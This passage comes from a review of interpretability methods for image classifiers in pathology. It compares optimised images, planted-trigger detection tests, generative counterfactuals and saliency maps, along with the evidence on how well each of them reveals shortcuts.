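On the bird images, photographs with low activations added 6.7 points, and edited pictures then added 1.8 more. Across four collections and two networks, the edited pictures improved on high- and low-activation photographs in seven of eight cases. They helped more with fine distinctions, such as those between bird species, than with ImageNet's broad categories. An AI judge may not learn from pictures as people do, so the result is mainly a reason to include low-activation photographs in future studies with people.

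### Features that experimenters planted

In all of these tasks, people predict a number inside the network, but a developer is more likely to want to know whether a classifier has learned something it should not have. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested for this by planting such faults in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They chose the triggers and briefly retrained the network on data that paired each trigger with a wrong label, so they knew the right answers.

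They planted twelve triggers, four of each type:

- **Patches.** They pasted a small picture into a photograph. A smiley emoji, for example, made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8 per cent of the time.
- **Styles.** They redrew the whole photograph in the texture and colours of another image, such as jaguar fur or wood grain.
- **Natural features.** They relabelled photographs that happened to contain a certain object. A fork made the network answer "cicada", though only 30.8 per cent of the time.

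Half the patches and styles worked on any photograph, and the other half worked only on photographs of one class. The changes lowered the network's accuracy on clean photographs by 2.9 percentage points.

The researchers also ran 16 saliency methods on photographs containing a patch trigger, using a VGG19 as well as the ResNet50. They measured how well each map correlated with the area the patch covered. Most methods did little or no better than an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no information about the network.

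For optimised images, they compared nine methods that construct or search for a trigger. Each method supplied ten pictures per trigger, and a separate group of 100 people for each method tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The best method averaged 49 per cent. If people who did not recognise the trigger guessed at random, about 42 per cent would have recognised it with that method. None of the methods worked for the style triggers.

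Four of the nine methods were feature visualisation in the narrow sense. Images that maximised the logit of the wrong class were among the best when a small auxiliary network, called a CPPN, generated them, and among the worst when the search used Fourier coordinates. The classifier and the target logit were the same in both cases, so a failure to see the trigger could be due to the coordinates of the search. Gustav and colleagues used Fourier coordinates for tissue. Maximising the class logit worked better than maximising ten hidden units that contribute to it, because many of those units had little to do with the trigger.

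The other leading methods searched for a small picture that changes the network's classification when pasted into photographs. This suits the task better than maximising a logit from noise, because a trigger is by definition something that makes the network assign other images to the target class.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from a competition held the following year, which also asked entrants to identify four secret triggers, all everyday objects. Two of the five entries found all four. One of these generated pictures to paste into photographs. The other, TextCAVs, produced no pictures. It measured how sensitive each class was to a list of named concepts and compared the altered network with a clean one. A developer who suspects a shortcut usually can't make this comparison, because they have no clean copy of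 the classifier.

Tagade and Rumbelow entered a form of activation maximisation with very weak priors and found three of the four triggers (spoon, carrot and chair). They reported that maximising the logit alone tended to hide the planted features behind stronger ones that the network had learned from ordinary photographs of the class. They therefore changed the objective and rewarded variety among the images, but this did not entirely solve the problem. A class visualisation can thus fail to show a shortcut that raises the logit if other features raise it more.

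### Why the two scores are not comparable

Casper and colleagues conclude that methods for constructing triggers "do more with less" than saliency maps. They are right that these methods need less input, because a saliency map can reveal a trigger, such as a smiley, only in an image that already contains it. A developer who has a photograph with the smiley on it can already see that the network classifies it as a bullfrog, and needs the map only to find out why.

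However, the two scores measure performance on different tasks. The saliency score measures whether a map covers the right area, and does not require a person to learn anything from the map. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels covers about 8 per cent of the photograph. If the network responds only to the smiley's mouth, and the mouth fills a quarter of the patch, a perfectly faithful map would mark only the mouth. Its correlation with the patch would be just 0.48, but a person shown this map would probably still spot the smiley.

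The score for optimised images measures whether people recognise the trigger in a list that contains it. A developer would have no such list, and naming the trigger unaided would presumably be harder. Casper and colleagues also note that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, which may make them easier to find than real faults. Even if everyone recognises the trigger in an optimised image, the image does not show whether that trigger caused the network's mistake on a given photograph, a question that a saliency map at least addresses.

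This kind of saliency score could not be computed for the style triggers, because a style covers every pixel. That leaves no smaller area for the map to match, so the correlation is undefined.

### How far the case for optimised images goes

People learn something from optimised images. They scored 82 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and even in the occlusion task they did better than people who saw no reference images. Optimised images can also reveal a feature missing from the available data. For example, if none of a developer's photographs contains a fork, the photographs with the highest "cicada" scores will show insects, while an optimised image may show a fork.

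But in the direct comparisons, real images were at least as helpful as optimised ones, and usually more helpful. The Fourier method did worst in several tests, and its images were almost useless for photographs slightly below the extremes. If a developer has a reasonable collection of test images, it makes sense to look first at the real images with the highest and lowest scores, then use optimised ones to find what those images might lack.

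### From photographs to tissue

None of the participants in these experiments had to interpret tissue. Experience with convolutional networks did not help Borowski and colleagues' participants, but this is weak evidence about pathologists, whose expertise is in what the images show. A pathologist may recognise a pattern of nuclei that a crowd worker would call purple dots. But naming the tissue in a class visualisation is easier than predicting how the classifier will respond to it.

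*L-WISE* (2024) offers some evidence that people can learn tissue categories from images that a network has selected and enhanced. It also presents the images in an order that suits learners. Novices trained this way on its histology task learned 22 per cent faster and did better on the final test. However, they were learning the correct categories, whereas a developer wants to know which features the classifier uses, and those may not be the ones that define the categories.

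People found units with clear object parts easiest, but they also did reasonably well on the early layers that Borowski and colleagues tested, whose units respond to stripes, textures and colours. The lack of distinct objects in tissue may therefore not count heavily against optimised images, although real images were still mostly better. The failure on style triggers, such as jaguar fur and wood grain, is more worrying because a stain shortcut resembles a style: it changes the colour of the whole patch and has no outline. A stain might be easier to spot because a shift towards blue is simpler than fur or wood grain, but no experiment has shown this.

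The tasks would need some changes. A pathologist can tell muscle from mucus without any explanation, so asking which of two patches has the higher muscle logit would be too easy if only one showed muscle. Both patches should show muscle, with clearly different logits. This test would also use less extreme logits. If nine classes are equally common and the muscle logit ranks every muscle patch above all the others, the typical muscle patch is at about the 94th percentile. Even at the 99th percentile, people could learn almost nothing about hidden units from optimised images.

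Covering a square would also be a poor way to test whether a reader understands how the classifier responds to texture. A 90-by-90-pixel square hides about 16 per cent of a patch, and the remaining muscle fibres may keep the logit almost as high. Zimmermann and colleagues found that people tended to do worse when the two occlusions had similar effects. Changing the stain or the size of the nuclei across the whole patch would be a better test.

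The real baseline patches should come from different patients, for the same reason as in the activation check. Gu and colleagues' results suggest adding patches that look similar but have low logits, such as stroma beside muscle, so that the reader can see what only the high-scoring patches have.

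## Case studies of networks trained on tissue

The people in those experiments judged networks trained on photographs. Early evidence on networks trained on tissue is scarce and consists mostly of optimised images that the researchers inspected themselves. Cossio (2022), in *Computational pathology in renal disease*, found very few studies in computational pathology that looked at a model's general behaviour instead of its individual predictions. Cossio had to use an example from brain pathology, in which researchers visualised the filters that responded most to each class and found patterns matching the tissue.

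Most of these studies optimised images for channels. Class logits came later, with Gustav and colleagues' work on UNI. A channel is the output of one filter across the whole image, and it has no class of its own. Many convolutional networks average each channel $k$ of the last convolutional layer over all positions, giving $\bar{A}_k$, and compute the logit as

$$S_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\,\bar{A}_k + b_c.$$

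In a network with two classes, the channel counts towards tumour only if its weight for tumour exceeds its weight for normal tissue. If the two weights are equal, the channel has no effect on the decision, even if its optimised image shows perfect tumour cells.

### A photograph network retrained on lymph nodes

In *Visualizing and Interpreting Feature Reuse of Pretrained CNNs for Histopathology*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Muller (2019) compared a network's channels before and after it learned to classify tissue. They retrained InceptionV3, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, to separate tumour from non-tumour on 24,775 patches from Camelyon17. During training, they flipped the patches and changed their hue and brightness at random. On 2,274 validation patches, the network reached an accuracy of 0.87 and an AUC of 0.97, which means that a random tumour patch scored higher than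 a random non-tumour patch 97 per cent of the time.

They optimised images for channels at several depths with Lucid, a software package for Olah and colleagues' method. Images for the retrained network took up to 3,584 steps each, and they call adjusting the settings "tedious". Without Lucid's change of coordinates, the images filled with high-frequency patterns.

In the early layers, the images showed simple textures both before and after retraining. In the deep layers, they showed collages of object-like shapes before retraining, and textures and simple repeated patterns afterwards. Graziani and colleagues attribute the change to the tissue, which consists largely of repeated nuclei and has far less variety than ImageNet. They mention that Kensert and colleagues had seen a similar loss of object-like shapes in a network that classified changes in cell shape, but had attributed it to a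 surplus of parameters.

Their explanation is plausible, but they changed several things at once. They visualised the retrained network with a different version of the software, an adaptation of Lucid for another programming library. They also adjusted its settings by hand, and someone who expects textures may stop adjusting when a clear texture appears. The number of classes also fell from 1,000 to two, and a network that only has to separate two kinds of photograph might lose its object-like shapes as well. Retraining InceptionV3 on two ImageNet classes and visualising both networks with the same software and settings would show how much of the change is due to tissue.

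Graziani and colleagues used Grad-CAM++ to see which parts of real patches mattered. Ordinary Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient over all positions, and tends to blur together many small objects of the same kind, such as nuclei. Grad-CAM++ uses a weighted average that keeps them more distinct. On patches with a tumour probability above 0.99, the maps concentrated on nuclei that varied markedly in size, shape and texture, a variation that pathologists also look for.

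However, these patches came from the tumour class, so many of their nuclei would be irregular anyway. If 80 per cent of the nuclei in a patch are irregular, a map that marked nuclei at random would mark irregular ones 80 per cent of the time. The examples are consistent with a network that detects irregular nuclei, but almost as consistent with one that responds to any dense group of nuclei. Counting the marked and unmarked nuclei, both regular and irregular, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

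### Texture in a network that has learned nothing

Graziani and colleagues also measured how much information about texture the activations contain. They used three of Haralick's texture measures, which start from a table of how often a pixel of grey level $i$ lies next to one of level $j$. If $p_{ij}$ is that frequency as a share of all neighbouring pairs, two of the measures are

$$\text{ASM} = \sum_{i,j} p_{ij}^2, \qquad \text{contrast} = \sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, p_{ij}.$$

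The angular second moment (ASM) is high when a few combinations of neighbouring grey levels dominate, and contrast is high when neighbours differ a lot. A patch of one flat grey has an ASM of 1 and a contrast of 0. A chessboard of two consecutive grey levels has an ASM of 0.5 and a contrast of 1. The third measure, correlation, describes how well one pixel's grey level predicts its neighbour's.

They computed the measures for 1,000 patches. At six depths in the network, they averaged each channel over all positions and fitted a linear regression to predict each measure from these averages. They did this for the retrained network, the ImageNet network and an InceptionV3 with random weights. $R^2$, the share of a measure's variation that the regression explains, was highest for the two trained networks and slightly lower for the random one.

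A random filter can carry this information because its responses vary more in a patch where neighbouring pixels differ more. Once the network sets negative responses to zero, more variation usually means a higher average. The regression only has to find a suitable combination of these averages. A high $R^2$ therefore shows that texture can be read from the activations, but not that the classifier uses it. Graziani and colleagues similarly say that the network's design acts as a prior on the features it extracts. They also cite the regressions as confirming that the network detects irregular nuclei, but the regressions are too weak to confirm this. The researchers measured texture over whole patches because they had no outlines of the nuclei.

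The group's earlier work on a tumour classifier, which they summarise, gives better evidence that a classifier uses texture. They estimated how changes along each texture direction affected the output. Contrast pushed the decision towards tumour, while ASM and correlation pushed it towards non-tumour.

The random network would have been just as useful as a control for the optimised images. If its deep channels also produced repeated textures under the same settings, the textures in the retrained network would be weak evidence of what it had learned from tissue.

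### The same slides with four colour treatments

Pocevičiūtė and colleagues reproduce a comparison that changed only the training data. It used a small version of GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, trained to find tumour in patches. Again the optimised images were for channels. There were four networks, all based on the same original slides:

- one trained on the unmodified patches
- one trained with random changes of colour and intensity
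- one trained after stain normalisation
- one trained on patches that a generator had translated to reduce the differences between medical centres

The patterns differed greatly between the four networks. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues point out that the network trained with random colour changes had become less sensitive to absolute colour.

Different patterns alone would be weak evidence of a treatment effect, because two networks trained on identical data from different random starts also learn different channels, and channel 12 in one has no particular counterpart in the other. The observation about colour is more convincing because it concerns the whole set of channels and matches the treatment's expected effect. Training several networks per treatment would show whether the differences between treatments exceed those between repeated runs.

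Graziani and colleagues varied hue during training, so the comparison also suggests that the colours in their images may come largely from the random start and the colour coordinates.

### Optimised images and gene activity

Badea and Stănescu (2020), in *Identifying transcriptomic correlates of histology using deep learning*, optimised images for channels whose activity rose and fell with that of particular genes. They trained several networks to recognise 39 normal human tissues, using 1,670 slides from donors whose gene activity had also been measured. Their patches were 506 micrometres wide, about 20 times the area of those in NCT-CRC-HE-100K, so they could contain whole glandular structures. The network they studied most, VGG16, correctly identified the tissue in 78 per cent of test patches, and in 94 per cent of slides when the predictions for all of a slide's patches were combined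 by voting.

For each of the 334 test slides, every channel was averaged over positions, and the averages were summed over all patches. These totals were then correlated across slides with the activity of some 56,000 genes. With 9,920 channels, this gave over 557 million channel-gene pairs. Under strict thresholds, 2,176 pairs remained, involving 74 genes and 346 channels.

One channel in a late layer correlated at 0.80 with PAX8, a gene that helps the thyroid to form and keep working. The image optimised for this channel showed round groups of blue cells around yellow-red interiors. Badea and Stănescu found it remarkably similar to thyroid tissue, whose cells surround hollow follicles. They attributed the odd colours to their use of ImageNet's statistics for colour normalisation. Images for earlier layers showed simpler patterns, such as blue and yellow edges.

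In a contrasting example from the pancreas, another late channel correlated at 0.93 with AMY2A, a gene for a digestive enzyme, but its optimised image showed mostly connective tissue with cells around it. Connective tissue does not make the enzyme. A saliency method also marked connective tissue in a real patch. Once Badea and Stănescu accounted for tissue type, the correlation fell to 0.11. The gene and the channel are both active in pancreas and inactive elsewhere, so they correlate across slides even if the gene is active in one part of the organ and the channel responds to another. After the same adjustment, 1,495 of the 2,176 gene-channel pairs had no clear link.

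The optimised image was useful here because it raised a doubt that could be checked with a separate calculation. The thyroid image was not checked in this way. Badea and Stănescu knew which tissue to expect when they judged the resemblance, and they show only a dozen selected examples. They could have asked someone who did not know the answers to match each image to one of the 39 tissues, a task in which random guesses would be right less than 3 per cent of the time. Even a perfect match would only show what activates a channel that helps the network recognise thyroid, and that channel may not be the strongest evidence the network uses.

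### DeepDream images as inputs

DeepDream is a form of activation maximisation that starts from a real image and exaggerates whatever a chosen layer already detects in it. Neves, Martinez and colleagues used it to make new inputs for a classifier (*Classification of H&E Images via CNN Models with XAI Approaches, DeepDream Representations*, 2023). They retrained a VGG19 on each of four small collections of H&E images, then altered every image to strengthen the activations of the network's 20th layer as a whole, without specifying a class. The program made 40 adjustments and worked at five sizes, each 1.4 times the last, so it altered coarse structure in a small copy before adding finer patterns.

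A ResNet50 then classified the altered images. The table gives its accuracy in per cent and the score for always choosing the larger class, calculated from the reported class sizes.

| Collection | Original images | DeepDream images | Grad-CAM maps | Always the larger class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, benign or malignant | 60.5 | 56.4 | 56.6 | 55.2 |
| Colorectal, benign or malignant | 81.0 | 71.5 | 55.1 | 55.6 |
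| Mouse liver, male or female | 68.8 | 62.7 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Mouse tongue, healthy or severe dysplasia | 78.2 | 58.6 | 63.5 | 75.0 |

The original images did best in every collection. The DeepDream images kept useful information about colorectal tumours, but on breast tissue they did little better than always choosing the larger class, and on tongue tissue they did worse.

Neves and colleagues then combined features from every kind of image, including the originals, selected up to 100 of them and tried eight standard classifiers. The best AUCs ranged from 0.994 to 1. These scores should be treated with caution, partly because some collections were as small as 58 images. Also, if VGG19 had learned an image's label in training, the changes it made could encode that label in the new image. A fair test would need images that were used neither to train VGG19 nor to select the features. No person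 had to learn anything from the DeepDream images, so the scores measure their value as data for another program, not as explanations.

### Generators that draw tissue

None of these optimised images looks quite like a stained slide. To get realistic images, researchers can train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces patches from random numbers and a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training adjusts the generator so that the second network classifies its patches as real. In a class-conditional GAN, the generator also receives a class label.

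Changing the label while keeping the random numbers the same produces a matched pair of patches with broadly similar layouts but different classes. For two types of lung cancer, one patch might show glands, as in adenocarcinoma, and the other keratin, as in squamous cell carcinoma. Blending the two labels gives a gradual transition. To connect the pairs to a particular classifier, the researcher keeps only those in which the classifier confidently assigns both patches to the intended classes.

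The classifier only selects among the pairs, because the generator learned the difference between the classes from the labels. If the squamous slides in the training data were also slightly more orange, the generator would draw keratin and an orange tint together, and a classifier that relies on either would accept the pair.

Pocevičiūtė and colleagues altered real patches with a related network, a Cycle-GAN. It learns from unmatched collections of tumour and healthy patches to translate each kind into the other, and translating a patch there and back has to restore the original. They show 25 tumour patches next to their healthy versions. The tumour classifier had high confidence on both the originals and the translations, which they take as proof that the translation worked. They suggest that such counterfactuals, which show how a patch would look if it belonged to another class, could give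 pathologists more confidence in a correct tumour prediction.

The translation changed the classifier's output. But the Cycle-GAN changed everything that distinguishes the two collections, and the classifier may have responded to only some of those changes. Higher confidence among pathologists would be partly misplaced if the changes that convinced them were not the ones that affected the classifier's output.

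### Moving a real patch across the decision boundary

In a counterfactual diffusion model, the classifier itself sets the direction of the change. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, built one called MoPaDi. An encoder condenses a patch $x_0$ into a vector $z$ of 512 numbers, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise from the patch with the help of $z$. The two train together to minimise

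$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, z) - \epsilon \big\rVert^2,$$

where $x_t$ is the patch after the program has added noise $\epsilon$ for step $t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of that noise. The estimate improves if $z$ describes the patch well, so training gives the encoder a reason to put useful information there.

To edit a patch, the program first runs the diffusion process in reverse to find the noise $x_T$ from which the model would redraw that patch. This noise preserves details that $z$ leaves out. The program then shifts $z$ and redraws the patch from the same noise:

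$$\hat{z} = z + \alpha d, \qquad \hat{x} = D(x_T, \hat{z}).$$

Here $D$ is the diffusion model, and $\alpha$, which includes a fixed scaling factor, sets the size of the edit. For the nine tissue types in NCT-CRC-HE-100K, the classifier is a linear layer on $z$, and $d$ is its weight vector for the target class. For traits recorded per patient, a transformer combines many patches, and $d$ is the gradient of the target logit with respect to one patch's $z$.

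This is gradient ascent on a logit, but it works in the encoder's feature space and starts from a real patch. If a patch has a logit of −3 for a class and the weight vector has length 2, moving $z$ by 1.5 in the direction of the weights brings the logit to 0, where the classifier is undecided, and a slightly larger move changes the prediction. Activation maximisation would continue until the logit stopped rising.

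The logit of $\hat{z}$ always rises with the linear classifier, but a large step can lower it with the transformer, because the gradient gives only the local direction of increase. With either classifier, the generated image must be tested separately, because the diffusion model may not reproduce everything encoded in $\hat{z}$. Žigutytė and colleagues therefore counted how often the prediction switched to the target class, and used independent classifiers to confirm the trends. They also studied microsatellite instability, a biomarker in colorectal cancer, on slides whose colours they had deliberately left unnormalised. When they separated staining from tissue structure, they found that structure accounted for most of the change in prediction.

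A developer can similarly separate the effects of structure and colour by giving the edited patch the original's stain colours. If the edit raised the logit from −2 to 3, and restoring the original colours lowers it to 2, then structure accounts for four of the five points. This measures a stain shortcut more directly than any class visualisation does.

Pathologists took part in two studies. In one, they watched patches change from original to counterfactual and noted which tissue features appeared or disappeared. A change is easier to describe than a single image because most of the patch stays the same. But their notes cover everything the generator changed, including changes that may not affect the classifier. In the other study, they tried to tell real patches from synthetic ones, which tests how realistic the generator's images are but provides no information about the classifier.

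MoPaDi's main limitation is that its classifiers work on its own encoder's features, so a hospital that already uses a classifier built on UNI would get an explanation of a different classifier trained for the same task. The two classifiers may agree on most patches and still rely on different features. Žigutytė and colleagues also caution that an edit shows what the classifier responds to and does not imply a biological cause.

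### Drawing from a foundation model's features

A generator can instead learn to produce patches from the features of an existing foundation model. In June 2026, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues did this for Virchow2 in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on more than 120 million patches to break each feature vector into about 30 active concepts, out of roughly 10,000 in regular use. Features rebuilt from these active concepts preserved over 80 per cent of the variation in the originals, and task-specific classifiers gave nearly the same predictions from them.

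They then raised one concept at a time, held the others fixed, and used a diffusion model to generate the resulting patch. As they raised one of the concepts, more lymphocytes appeared in the patch. Expert pathologists working with them confirmed that the concepts matched recognisable tissue features.

Kim and colleagues say that the real patches with the highest activations were often not enough to interpret a concept, because important differences in tissue can be subtle. In the experiments with photographs, real images usually helped people more than optimised ones. Tissue may be different, but Kim and colleagues did not test how well pathologists could predict a concept's activation from each kind of image.

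Their approach measures a concept's effect on the classifier without relying on generated images. The classifier takes the feature vector as its input, so a developer can increase the lymphocyte concept in that vector and measure the change in tumour probability. The generated patches are used to name the concept. If the diffusion model misrepresents it, the measurement is still valid but is attributed to the wrong concept. The edited vector may also describe a combination of features that no real patch has, in which case the measurement is a poor guide to how the classifier behaves in practice.

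Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers*, present HIPPO, a method that removes selected regions from a whole slide or adds regions to it, and measures how the prediction changes. It uses no synthetic tissue. This works for models that treat a slide as a collection of patches, because they still accept a slide with some patches missing. A patch classifier needs all 224 by 224 pixels, so anyone who removes a gland from a patch has to choose what to replace it with.

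## Saliency maps on tissue patches and how the two methods compare

Most saliency methods don't need to fill in a removed gland, because they leave the patch intact and compute a heat map from signals inside the classifier. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 100 studies and observed that most explanation methods in pathology work on an already trained network, depend on its internals and explain one case at a time.

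### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM builds its heat map from one convolutional layer, usually the last. Each channel $A^k$ of that layer is a small grid with $Z$ positions. The program passes the patch through the network, computes the gradient of the class logit with respect to this layer, and averages the gradient over each channel's grid:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}.$$

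It then adds up the channels with these averages as weights and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Finally, it stretches the small grid to the size of the patch and lays it over the tissue in colour.

Suppose the layer has a two-by-two grid and two channels, one that responds to crowded nuclei and one that responds to pink fibres:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

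If the weights for tumour are 0.5 and −0.4, the weighted sum is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.0 & -1.2 \\ 0.6 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The heat map keeps the 2.0 and the 0.6 on the left and shows nothing on the right.

In a network that averages each channel and then applies a linear layer, the four numbers before the cut add up to 0.6, which is the tumour logit minus its constant. The map shows the 2.6 points of evidence for tumour and leaves out the 2.0 points against it. If the same patch had no pink fibres, the total would be 3.0, but the map would look almost the same, with 2.0 and 1.0 on the left. Most software also rescales each map so that its highest value is bright red. A reader therefore can't judge from the map how strongly the classifier favours tumour.

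The procedure has to change for a classifier built on UNI. The linear layer uses only the class token, so the gradient at the last layer's output is zero for every other token and the map would be blank. Researchers have to take the tokens from before the last attention step and arrange them in their original grid.

### Relevance, occlusion and attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which VITAL uses to weight activations, gives a heat map when it continues down to the pixels. Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, used a rule for the convolutional layers that counts only positive contributions:

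$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+}\, R_j,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributes to unit $j$ in the next layer and $R$ is relevance. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its three inputs contributed 2, 1 and −1, they receive 4, 2 and 0. A different rule at the final layer keeps the signs, so their maps can also show evidence against cancer.

LRP gives every pixel its own value, so its maps are much finer than Grad-CAM's. But after many layers, a rule that passes on only positive contributions tends to produce a similar pattern for every class. *EVO-LRP* (2025) warns that standard LRP may be class-agnostic in this way.

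Occlusion needs no access to the network's internals. The program covers one part of the patch, records how far the logit falls, then moves to the next. With a 32-pixel square that moves 16 pixels at a time, a 224-pixel patch takes 169 runs of the classifier. Innani and colleagues point out that a solid square is not tissue and distorts the result. A white square on an H&E patch looks rather like fat or bare glass, so covering part of a muscle patch could raise the fat logit. A related method, LIME, hides many combinations of regions and fits a simple model to the results. *EVO-LRP* describes LIME's explanations as often coarse and unstable.

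Attention maps are made from the weights a vision transformer uses to mix its tokens. The simplest kind shows how much weight the class token in the last layer gives to each square, while attention rollout combines the weights from all layers. When UNI is frozen, these weights do not depend on the linear layer added on top. A patch's attention map is therefore the same for tumour as for muscle and would not change if the linear layer's weights were replaced with random numbers, so it can't show which shortcut that layer has learned.

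Some methods correct this by combining attention with gradients of the prediction. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compares several of them on breast MRI scans. Even with these methods, a high weight on one square need not mean that the tissue there mattered, because tokens exchange information in every layer.

### Small nuclei and evidence spread over the patch

The last convolutional layer of a ResNet50 outputs a 7 by 7 grid for a 224-pixel patch. Each grid square is 32 pixels wide, or 16 micrometres in NCT-CRC-HE-100K. In a patch of packed lymphocytes, a square that size holds about four nuclei, so Grad-CAM can't pick out a single lymphocyte. Hägele and colleagues show the same tissue with Grad-CAM and LRP, and argue that only LRP's finer map can locate structures smaller than a grid square. They are right, although a finer map can still mark the wrong pixels.

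A finer saliency map does not help when the evidence is spread across the whole patch. Galiger and Bodó (2023), in *Explainable patch-level histopathology tissue type detection*, trained a network that scores each small window of the patch separately and averages the scores. A heat map of these scores shows each window's exact contribution to the result rather than an estimate. With windows of 17 by 17 pixels, the network decided whether a patch of lung cancer contained lymphocytes with a validation accuracy of 0.94. Accuracy was 0.93 with 9-pixel windows and 0.88 with 33-pixel windows. The validation set had only 100 patches, so the difference between 0.93 and 0.94 means little, but small fragments of texture were clearly enough for this task.

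Suppose a patch contains 220 lymphocytes, and each adds about 0.04 to a lymphocyte logit of 8.8. A faithful map would mark them all about equally. But if the contributions range from 0.038 to 0.042, a program that stretches the colour scale from each map's lowest value to its highest will colour some nuclei blue and others red, and a reader will look for a difference between nuclei that contribute almost equally. Hägele and colleagues reduced this problem by scaling all their maps to the highest value found in any of them.

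The arrangement of cells is even harder to show in a heat map. A pathologist may recognise a cancerous gland by how its cells are positioned relative to each other, but a heat map can only colour the cells. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that such maps cannot unambiguously show how a group of cells is composed.

A map that marks something unexpected can still be useful. In *Deep learning integrates histopathology and proteogenomics at a pan-cancer level*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained a network to separate tumour from nearby normal tissue in six cancer types, using 2,755 slides from 657 patients. Its AUC was 0.995 per slide. Its saliency maps highlighted clusters of nuclei, and the densest highlighted areas consisted largely of immune cells in the stroma rather than tumour cells. The network may therefore partly detect inflammation, but the maps would look the same if it responded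 to any dense group of nuclei or to the amount of blue.

### Whether a map depends on what the network learned

Innani and colleagues distinguish two properties of a good explanation, causal validity and causability. An explanation has causal validity if the feature it highlights influences the prediction, and causability if it helps a pathologist reach a clinically meaningful understanding. A heat map over cancerous glands may look right to a pathologist even if the glands don't affect the classifier's prediction.

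Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised an early test of the first property in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps. A map that explains what the network has learned should change when the learned weights are removed. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, which drops negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed while the higher layers were randomised. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's. Both methods mostly traced edges in the photograph. A map that passes the test can still be wrong, but one that fails gives little information about the classifier.

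Graziani and colleagues used a similar control for tissue in *Evaluation and Comparison of CNN Visual Explanations for Histopathology* (2021). They measured how far heat maps overlapped with outlines of several types of nuclei. Maps from the trained network did not mark the nuclei more strongly than maps from a network with random weights, and the different methods largely disagreed about which areas mattered. Nuclei are dark spots on a pink background, so even random filters respond to them. A heat map that picks out nuclei is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has learned anything about them. This also weakens the group's earlier Grad-CAM++ examples.

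Deletion and insertion tests measure causal validity more directly. As *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes them, a deletion test removes squares of the image from most to least important and records the classifier's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence falls quickly and the area under the confidence curve is small. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the most important squares first, so a faithful map gives a large area.

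*Dual-stream attention-guided learning for weakly supervised whole slide image classification* (2025) reports both tests for Grad-CAM maps of the NCT-CRC test patches. It compares its own model, DSAGL, with three others and finds that DSAGL's maps mark the most decisive regions. All four models used the same saliency method, so the tests compare models rather than saliency methods. A model that quickly loses confidence when any part of a patch is removed would also score well on the deletion test, whatever its map showed. Comparable tests of classifiers built on a foundation model such as UNI are hard to find.

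The deletion test is also less informative when the evidence is diffuse. In the example with 220 lymphocytes, removing half of them leaves a logit of 4.4, which still gives a probability of 0.99 against a single other class with a logit of 0. The order of removal makes almost no difference, so the test can't distinguish a good map from a random one.

### Faults that heat maps exposed in tumour classifiers

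Hägele and colleagues offer the best evidence that saliency maps can reveal problems in tissue classifiers. They retrained GoogLeNet separately for melanoma, breast cancer and lung cancer on 200 by 200 pixel patches from TCGA, and made LRP maps for the class "cancer".

In one experiment, researchers replaced a 5 by 5 pixel square in the top left corner of every cancer patch with a single colour similar to those of H&E staining. The square was hardly visible on some patches. The retrained classifier scored 100 per cent on test patches with the same square, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem, but its heat maps concentrated on the corner. This pattern came from what the network had learned, which answers the concern that LRP might produce the same pattern for any classifier.

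A heat map could reveal this fault easily because the square covered 0.06 per cent of the patch and always lay in the same place, where no tissue feature could explain the highlighting. The researchers also knew where to look. A change in stain colour across the whole patch would not show up as a single spot on the heat map.

The labels caused a second fault. Each of 2,116 breast images had a label that described only the cell at its centre, so a patch with a healthy cell in the middle counted as healthy even if it had cancer cells near the edge. Maps averaged over the test set showed that the network had learned to concentrate on the centre, and it sometimes missed cancer elsewhere. When the researchers trained on randomly placed crops instead, relevance spread more evenly and the AUC improved by about 5 per cent.

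They also trained a melanoma classifier without examples of necrosis (dead tissue). On five test images, the LRP maps showed evidence for cancer in half of the necrotic areas, while a classifier trained on the full data handled them correctly. A map of the predictions for small patches would also have shown roughly where the errors were, but LRP could locate small areas more precisely.

Nobody has tested class visualisations on the same faults, so this comparison is only an expectation. An image optimised for "cancer" might show small flat squares, but probably all over the frame, because GoogLeNet averages its last channels over all positions. The reader would not learn that the squares came from a corner. The label fault would be harder to see, because it concerns where the evidence lies, and the random shifts used in activation maximisation suppress information about position. The missing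 necrosis would be harder still, because an image that maximises the cancer logit need not resemble the necrotic tissue that raises it by mistake.

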